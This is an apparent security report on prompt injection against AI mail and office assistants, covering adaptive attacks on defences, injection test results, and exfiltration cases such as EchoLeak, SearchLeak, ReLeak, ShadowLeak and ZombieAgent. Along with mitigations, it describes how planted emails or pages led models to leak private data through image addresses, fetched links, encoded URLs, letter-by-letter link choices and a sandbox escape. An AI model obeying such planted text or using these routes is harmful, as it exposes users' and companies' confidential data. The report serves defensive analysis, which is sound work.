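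Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most published tests of defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking were too easy. These tests usually try a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and adjust. The researchers used automated attacks that proposed a text, scored the result, kept what worked and tried again, often for many rounds. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the 12 defences they tested failed more than 90% of the time, although some were meant to stop jailbreaking rather than prompt injection.

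Marking text was one of the weaker defenses. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defenses as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, often by presenting the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's.

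Training a model on examples of attacks taught it to resist those attacks, but new ones still worked. MetaSecAlign, a defence that uses this training, had a reported success rate of 2% for fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but an adaptive search raised the attack success rate to 96%.

A detector is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%. Much of the attack text that got through looked like routine office business, so a detector strict enough to catch it would also have blocked genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers.

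These attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to one mailbox would lack. The automated search, for example, received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, while a stranger who emails the company learns nothing from a failed attack. But if the company uses a commercial product, the stranger can buy an account and test attacks on the product first.

### No successes in 720 attempts

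The main evidence for optimism is a July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, in which all 720 attacks on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode failed. Auto mode scans incoming text for planted instructions and checks each proposed action against what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that Trajectory Labs kept its 72 scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with a comparable automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

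With auto mode's checks switched off, attacks on the three Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 per model). Most of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, which is encouraging for a mail assistant that runs without such checks.

A result of zero is still compatible with a small risk. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 720 attempts is (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

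*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%

But ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, because a model that resists a planted text once will probably resist it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 4%.

The test also used a fixed set of attacks, which Trajectory Labs optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then ran on the newer ones. It therefore didn't measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to Opus 5. An attack counted as successful only if it led to an irreversible, harmful action such as data theft or fraud, so a misleading summary wouldn't have counted.

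Other figures from 2026 also show low attack success rates, though seldom zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. These tests differ too much in difficulty for the companies to be ranked by their percentages.

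Independent researchers have found attacks that get through auto mode. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes one that spreads planted text through the source code of a software library. When a user asked Claude Code to check the library for security problems, the attackers could run their own code on the user's machine. The affected models included Sonnet 5, which had a perfect record in the Trajectory Labs test. The attack also worked on OpenAI's Codex.

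A better-known result from August 2026 is weaker evidence about prompt injection. Willison (2026) reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had defeated auto mode with Opus 5 by getting it to run code that loaded a malicious file. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that the main attack worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack worked in three and four of five runs, respectively. A reader then pointed out that the model had never followed a planted instruction, and Willison agreed. Rehberger had shown a different weakness, that auto mode can miss malicious software.

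### False data instead of commands

Models that have learned to ignore planted commands can still treat planted information as true. Choi and colleagues attacked an agent running GPT-5.2 with text that contained no commands. Software usually passes emails to a model as structured data, with punctuation separating the sender's name from the body. In this attack, the body of one email imitated that punctuation, so the model read it as two emails, the second apparently from a trusted colleague. An ordinary program would reject the imitation because it isn't exact, but a language model often accepts an approximate match.

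Ordinary planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts in this study. False data succeeded 49.1% of the time against the agent with no added defence. A detector made by Meta caught 326 of 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 false-data attacks.

Choi and colleagues had more success when they added a random string to the name of each field, such as "sender", and told the model to trust only fields with the right string. In a separate test of six models, this reduced the success rate of false data from between 31% and 43% to 3% or less. This method can't protect free-form prose, which has no fields. Removing suspicious punctuation also stopped most attacks, but it damaged addresses and file names that the model needed, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from above 81% to about 70%.

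The researchers found the same weakness in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, among other products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but the researchers were still in contact with the companies when they published in July 2026, so the flaws may not have been fixed. A mail assistant with this weakness could tell an employee that the finance director had approved a payment, citing a message that the director never sent.

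### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can send another message, or send the same one to everyone in the company. If each of *n* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per message | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

A model that resists 99.9% of attacks is more likely than not to fail at least once in 1,000 independent attacks. Most mailboxes, however, receive very few attacks.

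Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and 100 attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, when independence would have made success practically certain. In a restricted programming environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. The formula overstates the effect of repeated attempts because some targets keep resisting, but repetition still raised the success rate several times over in the first two cases.

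Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% that works. He quotes a more optimistic view from Anthropic's Cat Wu, who said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the remaining risk is far lower than with an average human reviewer. Anthropic supports the comparison with a study of 1,053 paid testers, who were shown one dangerous command among their routine approval requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which accompanied the release of Opus 4.5, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

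The comparison with human reviewers is a good argument for using auto mode instead of asking a programmer to approve every command. It doesn't help much with the mail assistant, because nobody approves the passages that retrieval copies into its context, and a summary contains no command to block. The assistant's protection depends mostly on the model's resistance to injection. A company with thousands of mailboxes has to assume that a determined attacker will eventually overcome that resistance, so Willison's standard is safer for deciding what the assistant may read.

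## How displayed answers leak data

The mail assistant has no tool for sending anything, so a stranger whose email has steered it still needs a way to get what it found. The chat window can provide one by showing a picture in the assistant's answer. The employee's browser has to request the picture from a server, and that request can contain private data.

### An address that carries data

Assistants often write their answers in Markdown, a notation that marks headings, links and images with ordinary punctuation. The chat window converts the Markdown into a formatted page. Markdown gives only an image's address, so the browser has to fetch the picture from a server. The request includes the full address, which web servers usually log.

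An attacker can exploit this in four steps.

1. The planted text tells the model to find something private and to put an image in its answer. The image's address should start with the attacker's domain and continue with the private text.
2. The model writes the answer, which at this stage is only text.
3. The employee's browser displays the answer, finds the image and requests the address.
4. The attacker's server logs the request. It doesn't need to return a picture, because the data has already arrived.

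A link can carry data in the same way, but the browser requests its address only when the user clicks the link. The visible label can be any text, such as "renewal terms", so the user may not notice what the address contains.

The browser that displays the model's answer to the employee also contacts whatever servers the answer names. The answer can therefore leak data to an attacker even though the model never contacts the attacker and only the employee sees the answer.

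By mid-2025, researchers had found versions of this attack in a dozen products, according to Willison (2025) in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment on a research report of the same title. A developer can try to stop the attack by screening the text that goes into the model, removing links and images from the answer, and limiting which servers the browser may contact. Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three kinds of safeguard.

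### EchoLeak: four safeguards and one email

Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, reported EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both companies published details on 11 June. The attack was zero-click, meaning the victim didn't have to open or click anything the attacker sent. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the attacker's email.

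Ravia (2025), in the original *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the researchers got past each safeguard in turn.

**The injection classifier.** Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions in incoming text. This could work only if those instructions looked different from ordinary correspondence. The researchers worded theirs as requests to the employee and never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI. Colleagues and suppliers often send such requests, so the email looked normal. Ravia adds that developers have too few realistic examples of injection to train such classifiers well.

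**The link filter.** Copilot used a filter to remove external links from its answers. The filter looked for the common form of Markdown link, in which the address directly follows the label. Markdown also has a reference style, which keeps the label in the text and puts the address on a separate line, like a footnote. The filter missed these links, but the chat window displayed them as working links, so an attacker could steal data if the employee clicked one.

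Copilot applied the same filter to images, and the same change of notation got an image past it. Browsers load images automatically, so the attack no longer needed a click, and even an employee who would never follow an odd link was exposed.

A content security policy is a web page's list of the domains from which the browser may load images and other resources. The attacker's domain wasn't on the list for Copilot's page, so the browser refused to request the image. The list included many of Microsoft's own services, however. Microsoft relied on the list to prevent leaks, which would work only if the allowed domains didn't pass requests on to other domains.

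Some of those services, however, will fetch another web address on request. In this server-side fetch, the service's own servers make the request on someone's behalf, so the browser's restrictions don't apply. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found one in Microsoft Teams that didn't require an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed. Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data, and the attacker's server logged the request.

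Teams was also a confused deputy. Copilot's page trusted Teams but not the attacker, and Teams acted for anyone who supplied an address. The policy couldn't prevent this because it governs only the browser, not Microsoft's servers.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, retrieved documents and the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker didn't need to know what was there, because they asked in the email for whatever was most sensitive. They also told the email's supposed recipient not to mention it, so that Copilot wouldn't cite it as a source. Ravia compares the attack to a Unix program that runs with more rights than the person who starts it. He calls the general fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent.

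According to Ravia, a customer's administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack, and Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public accounts, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that a victim would have seen at most something like a broken image.

### SearchLeak: a component that only searches

Copilot Enterprise Search is closer to the mail assistant than Copilot's general chat is, because it is designed to search a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, showed that an attacker could steal data through it with a single click. The Next Web reports that Microsoft had assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June.

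Like CoSnitch, the attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained the attacker's instructions. This time, the instructions were in the part of the link meant for a search query. Because the domain belonged to Microsoft, filters that look for suspicious links were unlikely to block it. Varonis had used the technique in Reprompt, an attack on Copilot Personal, and was surprised that it still worked against the business product, which was supposed to have more safeguards.

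The instructions were for Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. As a safeguard, Microsoft sanitised the answer, or made any dangerous markup in it harmless. It did this by wrapping the text so that the browser would show the code for an image as plain characters and load nothing.

The wrapping happened too late. Like most assistants, Copilot streams its answers, displaying the words as the model generates them. The order of events was as follows:

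1. Copilot began streaming an answer that contained an image.
2. The browser displayed the unfinished answer and requested the image.
3. Copilot finished generating, and the safeguard wrapped the answer.

By the third step, the data had already leaked. The safeguard would have worked if the browser had waited for the complete answer. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

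The content security policy still kept the browser from contacting the attacker directly, but it allowed images from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. When a user searches Bing by image, Bing's servers fetch the picture from an address the user supplies. The researchers used this feature as EchoLeak had used Teams. The browser sent a permitted request to Bing, and Bing fetched the attacker's address, which contained the email's title.

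Bing's domain was already on the list of allowed domains that Ravia published in 2025. After EchoLeak, anyone checking that list for services that fetch other addresses could have found Bing's public search-by-image feature.

An email's title alone can give an attacker a security code. In Varonis' example, the attacker's log includes a request containing "Your_Security_Code_847291". The Hacker News notes that such codes often stay valid for a few minutes, long enough for an automated script to take over an account. The same method could also reach the contents of emails, calendar entries and any indexed file the victim could open.

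Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale and 6.5 on the industry's ten-point severity scale. The US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 on the same ten-point scale. Microsoft has fixed the flaw on its servers. Varonis demonstrated the attack and did not report seeing anyone else use it.

Varonis argues that every step in the attack was necessary, and that without the instructions in the web address the attacker could not have put an image into the answer. That is true of the attack Varonis built, but an attacker could instead plant instructions in an email, for example, and the user would not have to click anything.

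### ReLeak: three more ways out

Researchers soon demonstrated this. Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026) presents them in *ReLeak* as a sequel to EchoLeak.

All three began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot would not carry out openly malicious instructions but could be tricked by ones that looked like legitimate requests. Microsoft's injection classifier stopped none of the three, eighteen months after a similar disguise had gotten past it in EchoLeak.

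The attacks differ in how the data got out.

| Route out | Catalogue number | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Image fetched through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
| Link in a generated file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Code run in a sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

The Bing attack started with an email, as EchoLeak did, and sent data out in a way similar to SearchLeak. Copilot put private data into the address of an image, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in the Russian report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), compares the attack with SearchLeak and notes that SearchLeak needed at least one click.

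In the second attack, the email caused Copilot to create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with private data in its address. Copilot saved the document to the company's OneDrive or SharePoint storage, where Microsoft's servers process new files in the background. The servers requested the link while processing the document, so someone watching the chat window would not have seen the data leave. Antipov reports that in tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the document.

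The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the model write and run short Python programs. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation guaranteed had no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke the isolation, and a program in the sandbox sent the data directly to an outside server. The flaw's severity score rose from an initial 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

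Only the Bing attack would threaten the mail assistant, because the attack needed only an answer on a screen. Creating a document changes stored data, so a component that can do it isn't read-only. The code interpreter is harder to classify. Microsoft intended it to calculate and not to send anything, so a component that has it could still count as read-only by design. In practice, that label would depend entirely on the sandbox, and a component that only looks things up and answers questions doesn't need to run programs.

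Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fix date for each flaw and says that customers don't need to install anything. Microsoft closed the sandbox route within about seven weeks of the report. The Bing route took 12 to 16 weeks, although of the three flaws it most resembled an attack Microsoft had already dealt with.

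### No known victims

Researchers have reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak outside their own tests. When Cato published, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

This is only partly reassuring. An employee who lost data this way would probably have noticed nothing, and the company's network records would show a browser contacting Teams or Bing, which is routine in most offices. The lack of customer reports is therefore weak evidence that no data was stolen. Microsoft is better placed to know, because its own servers made the final request to the attacker in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, so its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers deserves more weight.

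Ravia and Varonis each demonstrate an attack chain that worked, but neither gives a success rate. A company can conclude that the routes existed, but it can't work out how likely it was to lose anything.

### Why the same attack came back

Faisal attributes the recurrence to Copilot's growth, as displaying images, writing files and running code each created a new way for data to leave. This explanation fits the attacks through files and the sandbox but not the Bing attack, because at the time of EchoLeak Copilot was already displaying images and Bing was already on the list of allowed domains.

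Cato blames an underlying weakness, Copilot's inability to reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. That weakness is real and explains why the planted text kept working, but it doesn't explain why data could still leak through displayed answers. An image's address is ordinary data, and conventional software can decide whether to request it without knowing why the model wrote it.

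The more likely reason for the Bing attack is that Microsoft fixed particular routes but not the general weakness. EchoLeak had shown that a service on the allowed list could pass data to an attacker. If Microsoft had then removed every service that fetches other addresses, SearchLeak would have failed at its last step. Varonis says that Microsoft patched SearchLeak but doesn't say which of the three faults it fixed. Cato still reported a similar route through Bing within ten weeks of the SearchLeak disclosure.

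Search by image has to fetch images, and Teams has to fetch a web page to preview it. Someone presumably allowed Bing's domain because Copilot needed to display pictures from search results. Each of these decisions is sensible alone, and in a large company the people who make them may never meet. Tymshare lost its billing file through a similar combination of harmless-looking decisions.

The run of discoveries could reflect better searching rather than a worse product. Copilot is a popular target, and researchers have become faster at finding its faults. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents to write test scenarios, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Varonis and Cato also sell security products, so both benefit when customers worry about Copilot.

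Even so, Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" seems fair about the ways data can leave. Microsoft had eighteen months to stop a language model's text from causing requests to arbitrary servers, a problem web developers know how to handle. It can't be blamed for failing to solve prompt injection itself, which nobody has solved.

### Repairs at the point of display

Reddy and Gujral rated eight possible defences against the steps of an attack like EchoLeak. They expect four to stop a zero-click leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a signed proxy for images, and human approval of external content. Most of these act on the request itself and would work whatever the model had written. Reddy and Gujral expect the leak to succeed despite other measures, such as marking untrusted text in the prompt and monitoring outgoing data.

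Their ratings are theoretical because they ran no experiments, and they aren't entirely consistent. In the table, they mark a rule that keeps external content out of internal answers as failing to stop the leak, but in the text they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule. The general direction of the ratings is still sound, and the later attacks support it.

Varonis recommends treating streamed output as untrusted and sanitising it as the browser displays it, so the software has to check each piece of an answer before the browser receives it. Checking after the Markdown has been converted into page elements is safer than searching the raw text, because all images then take the same form, whatever notation produced them. EchoLeak's reference-style links would not have evaded this check. Reddy and Gujral add that developers should permit a small set of elements, such as paragraphs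 and emphasis, and drop everything else. Such a filter removes output the developers didn't anticipate, whereas a filter that lists forbidden forms lets it through.

**Blocking external images.** A mail assistant can answer questions about supplier contracts without showing pictures from the web. If its page's content security policy blocks outside images, an image that gets past the sanitiser still won't load. Blocking them would be more disruptive for a product like Copilot, which has features that depend on images. The list Ravia published includes several servers whose names suggest they only supply icons.

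A developer who needs some outside images can use a signed proxy. The company's own server fetches each picture, but only if the address carries a valid, unexpired signature. The model can't forge the signature, so it can't invent a new address that works. This protection fails if software automatically signs every address it finds in the model's finished answer, because it would sign the attacker's address too.

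Varonis advises security teams to treat any allowed domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible exit for data. Reddy and Gujral suggest allowing only the company's own domains, and only those the application needs, but ownership alone would not have helped Microsoft, because Teams and Bing are its own services. Auditors also have to check what each service does with a request. Broad entries need particular care. Copilot's list, for example, allowed every site under SharePoint's domain, including those of other customers, one of whom could be the attacker.

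An allowed domain can also change hands. In September 2025 Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, the attack that planted instructions in Salesforce's sales leads. Salesforce's content security policy still listed a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered it, and until Salesforce closed the route, the browser would load images from a server they controlled. A single audit of the allowed domains wouldn't prevent a repeat, because a registration can expire after the audit.

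Customers of a hosted product can't make these repairs themselves. The Hacker News suggests watching for Copilot links with long encoded instructions and for unusual requests to Bing's image search, and reducing the amount of data Copilot indexes. Watching for these links doesn't help against an attack that arrives by email, since there is no such link to find. Indexing less data helps against every version of the attack because it limits what the component can retrieve and therefore what an attacker can steal.

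Even with these measures, data can still leak through links, though less easily. A developer can remove external links from answers or display the full address so that the user can see what it contains. Removing the links is safer, because few people read a long address before clicking. An employee who wants to visit a supplier's website can find it without the assistant's help.

These fixes also apply only to the window where the answer appears. They would not have stopped the background processing of a generated file or a program escaping its sandbox, and they do not stop a component that has a tool for opening web pages from sending data out in a request before it displays anything.

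## How reading tools send data out

Suppose the company now lets the mail assistant open web pages to compare a supplier's offer with the prices on the supplier's website. The assistant still counts as read-only, because the new tool is meant for reading. But to read a page, it has to send the page's address to a server, and whoever runs the server can see that address.

A stranger can send an email that makes the model request a page on the stranger's server and include a confidential price in the address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that an address can carry "more than a destination".

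The effect is the same as when a browser loads a planted image, but here the assistant's software makes the request before the answer is finished, so safeguards in the chat window can't stop it.

Programmers distinguish web requests that fetch something (GET) from those that submit something (POST). A tool limited to GET can still send data out in the address it requests. dyb makes this point in *The Read-Only Lie* about the web tool in Anthropic's Claude, which can make only GET requests.

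A search query sends data to whoever runs the search. When the assistant searches the employee's mailbox, the query goes to the mail server, which already holds the mail. A query to a public search engine goes to the company that runs the engine, which may be undesirable but doesn't normally help the stranger. The risk depends on who receives the request, and a tool's name doesn't always make that clear.

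### Notion's search tool

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, added AI agents in September 2025. The agents' web search tool accepted full web addresses as well as search terms. Within days, the security firm CodeIntegrity used it to steal data in a demonstration.

Researchers made a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report and hid instructions in it as white text on a white background. When a user uploaded the file and asked for a summary, the agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4, read a private list of clients and their revenue, combined the entries into a URL on the attacker's server, and passed it to the search tool. The agent could also edit documents, but the theft needed only reading and searching.

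The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) reports that Notion responded by improving its detection of planted instructions and asking users to approve any suspicious or model-written link before an agent opens it. Administrators can also turn off the agents' web access. Willison suggested a narrower fix, making the search tool refuse addresses. That would have blocked this attack and still let agents search the web, whereas approval works only if the user notices the client list inside a long address.

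### ShadowLeak and the provider's servers

ChatGPT's Deep Research feature reads sources and writes a report, and users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how researchers at the security firm used one email to make Deep Research leak the contents of an inbox. When the user asked for research on the day's mail, the agent read the attacker's email along with a genuine one from HR. It then opened a URL on the attacker's server, and the URL contained an employee's name and home address. The user saw nothing unusual and didn't have to open the email.

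The attack took several attempts to build. The agent refused plain requests to send personal details, and it treated the attacker's web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Directing the agent to a specific tool for opening pages helped, but it still wouldn't put readable personal details in an address. It did so only when the email told it to encode the details first and described this as a security measure. The encoding didn't keep the details secret, but the software that carried out the request now received what looked like a meaningless string. Radware reports that the final version worked every time but doesn't say how many times it tried.

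With EchoLeak, the employee's browser requested the image, so the request at least crossed the company's network. ShadowLeak's request went directly from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's, so the company's web filters and the monitoring software on its computers could not detect it. OpenAI already limited the addresses from which ChatGPT could display images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages that Deep Research could open.

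Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

### How often the answer looks harmless

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested whether a user could notice such a leak by reading the answer. They built an assistant on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download. When a user mentioned a web address, the software fetched a preview of the page and added it to the context. The context also held a secret, such as the key that one program uses to log in to another, and the model had a tool for making web requests. The user always asked for a summary of the page.

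Lan and colleagues planted instructions in a page's title, its description for search engines, its body or the text of its links. The address led to the page either directly or through a chain of redirects, and the instructions told the model to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The attacker's server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs (88%) and in none of 120 further runs with harmless pages.

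In 95% of the 423 successful attacks, the secret left only through the web request and the summary looked harmless, so someone who checked every summary would have missed those leaks.

Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable but harder to detect. The attacker's server received something in 238 of the 240 runs that sent the secret whole and in 185 of the 240 that split it. The share of runs whose first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 97% to 26%. The paper gives 16% for the first three requests together, but under its own definition that figure can't be lower than the figure for the first request alone, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

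The team also tested defences, with 30 runs for each. Adding a warning to the developer's instructions never to obey web content reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference on its own, and the attack still succeeded in 57% of runs when both measures were used. A list of permitted domains stopped every request, as did a filter for suspicious addresses.

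The test was easy for both of these successful defences. The attacker's domain was obviously not on the permitted list, and the filter blocked addresses containing the word "collect", which was in the attack's own address. When the researchers turned on a filter for random-looking strings, the model stopped trying to send anything, which is hard to explain. Lan and colleagues suggest that it avoided such strings because of the monitoring, but the filter checked requests only after the model had written them, and the described set-up gave the model no information about the filter.

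The 88% figure shouldn't be applied to commercial products, because the model is small and dated, its instructions were minimal, and the secret was already in its context. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the 2026 tests of Claude models suggest the opposite. The 95% figure is more likely to apply to commercial products, since a model that complies with a planted request can still write a good summary.

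### A channel in both directions

A web request also returns a page. An attacker who runs the server can read what the model sent and put further instructions in the reply, which helps if the attacker doesn't know in advance what the mailbox contains.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that let a person control a victim's Microsoft 365 Copilot session live. Lahav works at Rubrik Zero Labs, a security firm's research group. When the victim asked Copilot about a malicious document, hidden instructions made Copilot run code that escaped its sandbox and connected to the attacker. The attacker could then type prompts into the session, read Copilot's full answers and decide what to ask next. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that Microsoft paid a $48,000 bounty for the underlying flaw and patched it in June 2026.

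ChatMate wouldn't work against the mail assistant, which can't run code. But Varonis's Reprompt, which Lahav names as the closest earlier attack, used only Copilot's normal internet access. The attacker's server chose each new instruction based on Copilot's previous responses. Any component that opens pages on an attacker's server could be vulnerable to the same method.

### Lampson's confinement problem

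The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without letting the program pass that data to whoever owns the program. Lampson called guaranteeing this the confinement problem.

Even if the program can't access its owner's files, it can still leak data. It could leave data in a temporary file that the owner reads later, or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, while another program measures the slowdowns and decodes the pattern. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information.

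dyb applies the term to web requests made by language models. In Lampson's scheme, such a request more closely resembles the bill. Its designers did intend it to tell an outsider something, namely which page to send, and the program hides private data in that legitimate message.

Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program, but he considered this impractical. He proposed that when a channel has to stay open, the customer, not the program, should determine what goes through it. Several newer rules for language models apply this idea to web addresses.

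### How much a choice of links can carry

A model doesn't have to write private data into an address in order to send it. An attacker can supply a set of ready-made links and read the data from which ones the model opens. Choosing one of *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits, so a choice among 26 links, one for each letter, carries

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

A six-digit security code has a million possible values, or log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits. The model can send it by choosing one of ten links for each digit. Twenty yes/no signals would also be enough, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

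| Links to choose from | Bits per request | Requests needed for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |

Software that checks each request for secrets will find none, because every address existed beforehand and the order of the requests encodes the secret.

These figures are upper limits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that requests can arrive out of order and that a browser may answer a repeated request from its cache without contacting the server. The method is also slow, since a contract of 10,000 letters would take about 10,000 requests. It suits short secrets such as names, passwords and security codes. A supplier could learn from a single bit whether the company intends to renew.

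### Spelling out a name

Researchers have used this method against both ChatGPT and Claude. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as it received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that got around this by supplying a separate link for every letter and digit. To keep the characters in order, the researchers made 36 new links for each position, so a 20-character text needed 720 links. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

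Anthropic had a stricter rule that let Claude's fetch tool open an address only if the user had typed it or Claude's search tool had returned it. An instruction to add private data to an address would fail even if the model followed it. But Willison (2026) explains that the tool also opened links found on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed how to exploit that exception.

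Paul built a website for a fake coffee shop, with instructions that Claude had to find the user's profile by moving through an alphabetical index. Each page linked to a page for each possible next letter. By following these links, with one request per letter, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which were in its stored memories of earlier conversations.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself and didn't pay Paul a bounty. It has since fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

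### Restricting which addresses a model may open

Developers could instead tell the model more firmly to keep secrets, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), planted requests to pass on a secret succeeded in 31.9% of trials under one confidentiality policy. A policy that forbade revealing the secret in any form reduced this to zero, but one that only listed specific forbidden behaviours let 48.8% through. The model leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials through OpenAI's API, but in none of 48 trials in ChatGPT. The researchers couldn't tell what had protected ChatGPT, though it may have been a safeguard outside the model.

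Anthropic's revised rule is a safeguard of this kind. Ordinary software allows a request only if the user typed the address or the search tool returned it. This blocks both model-written addresses and Paul's chain of links. It also prevents Claude from following a useful reference from one page to the next unless the user pastes the address or a search finds it. In theory, an attacker with many pages in the search results could still receive data by observing which ones Claude opens.

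OpenAI's rule depends on whether an address is already public. The company's crawler, a program that explores the web without access to any user's conversations, records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can automatically load any address in this record. If an address isn't there, the software either has the model try another site or warns the user and requests approval. An address that combines the attacker's domain with a confidential price won't be in the record, because nobody published it before the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the company applies the same check to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

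This rule is more flexible than Anthropic's because it lets ChatGPT follow links between public pages. But it interrupts work that involves very new or private pages, and OpenAI acknowledges that frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking.

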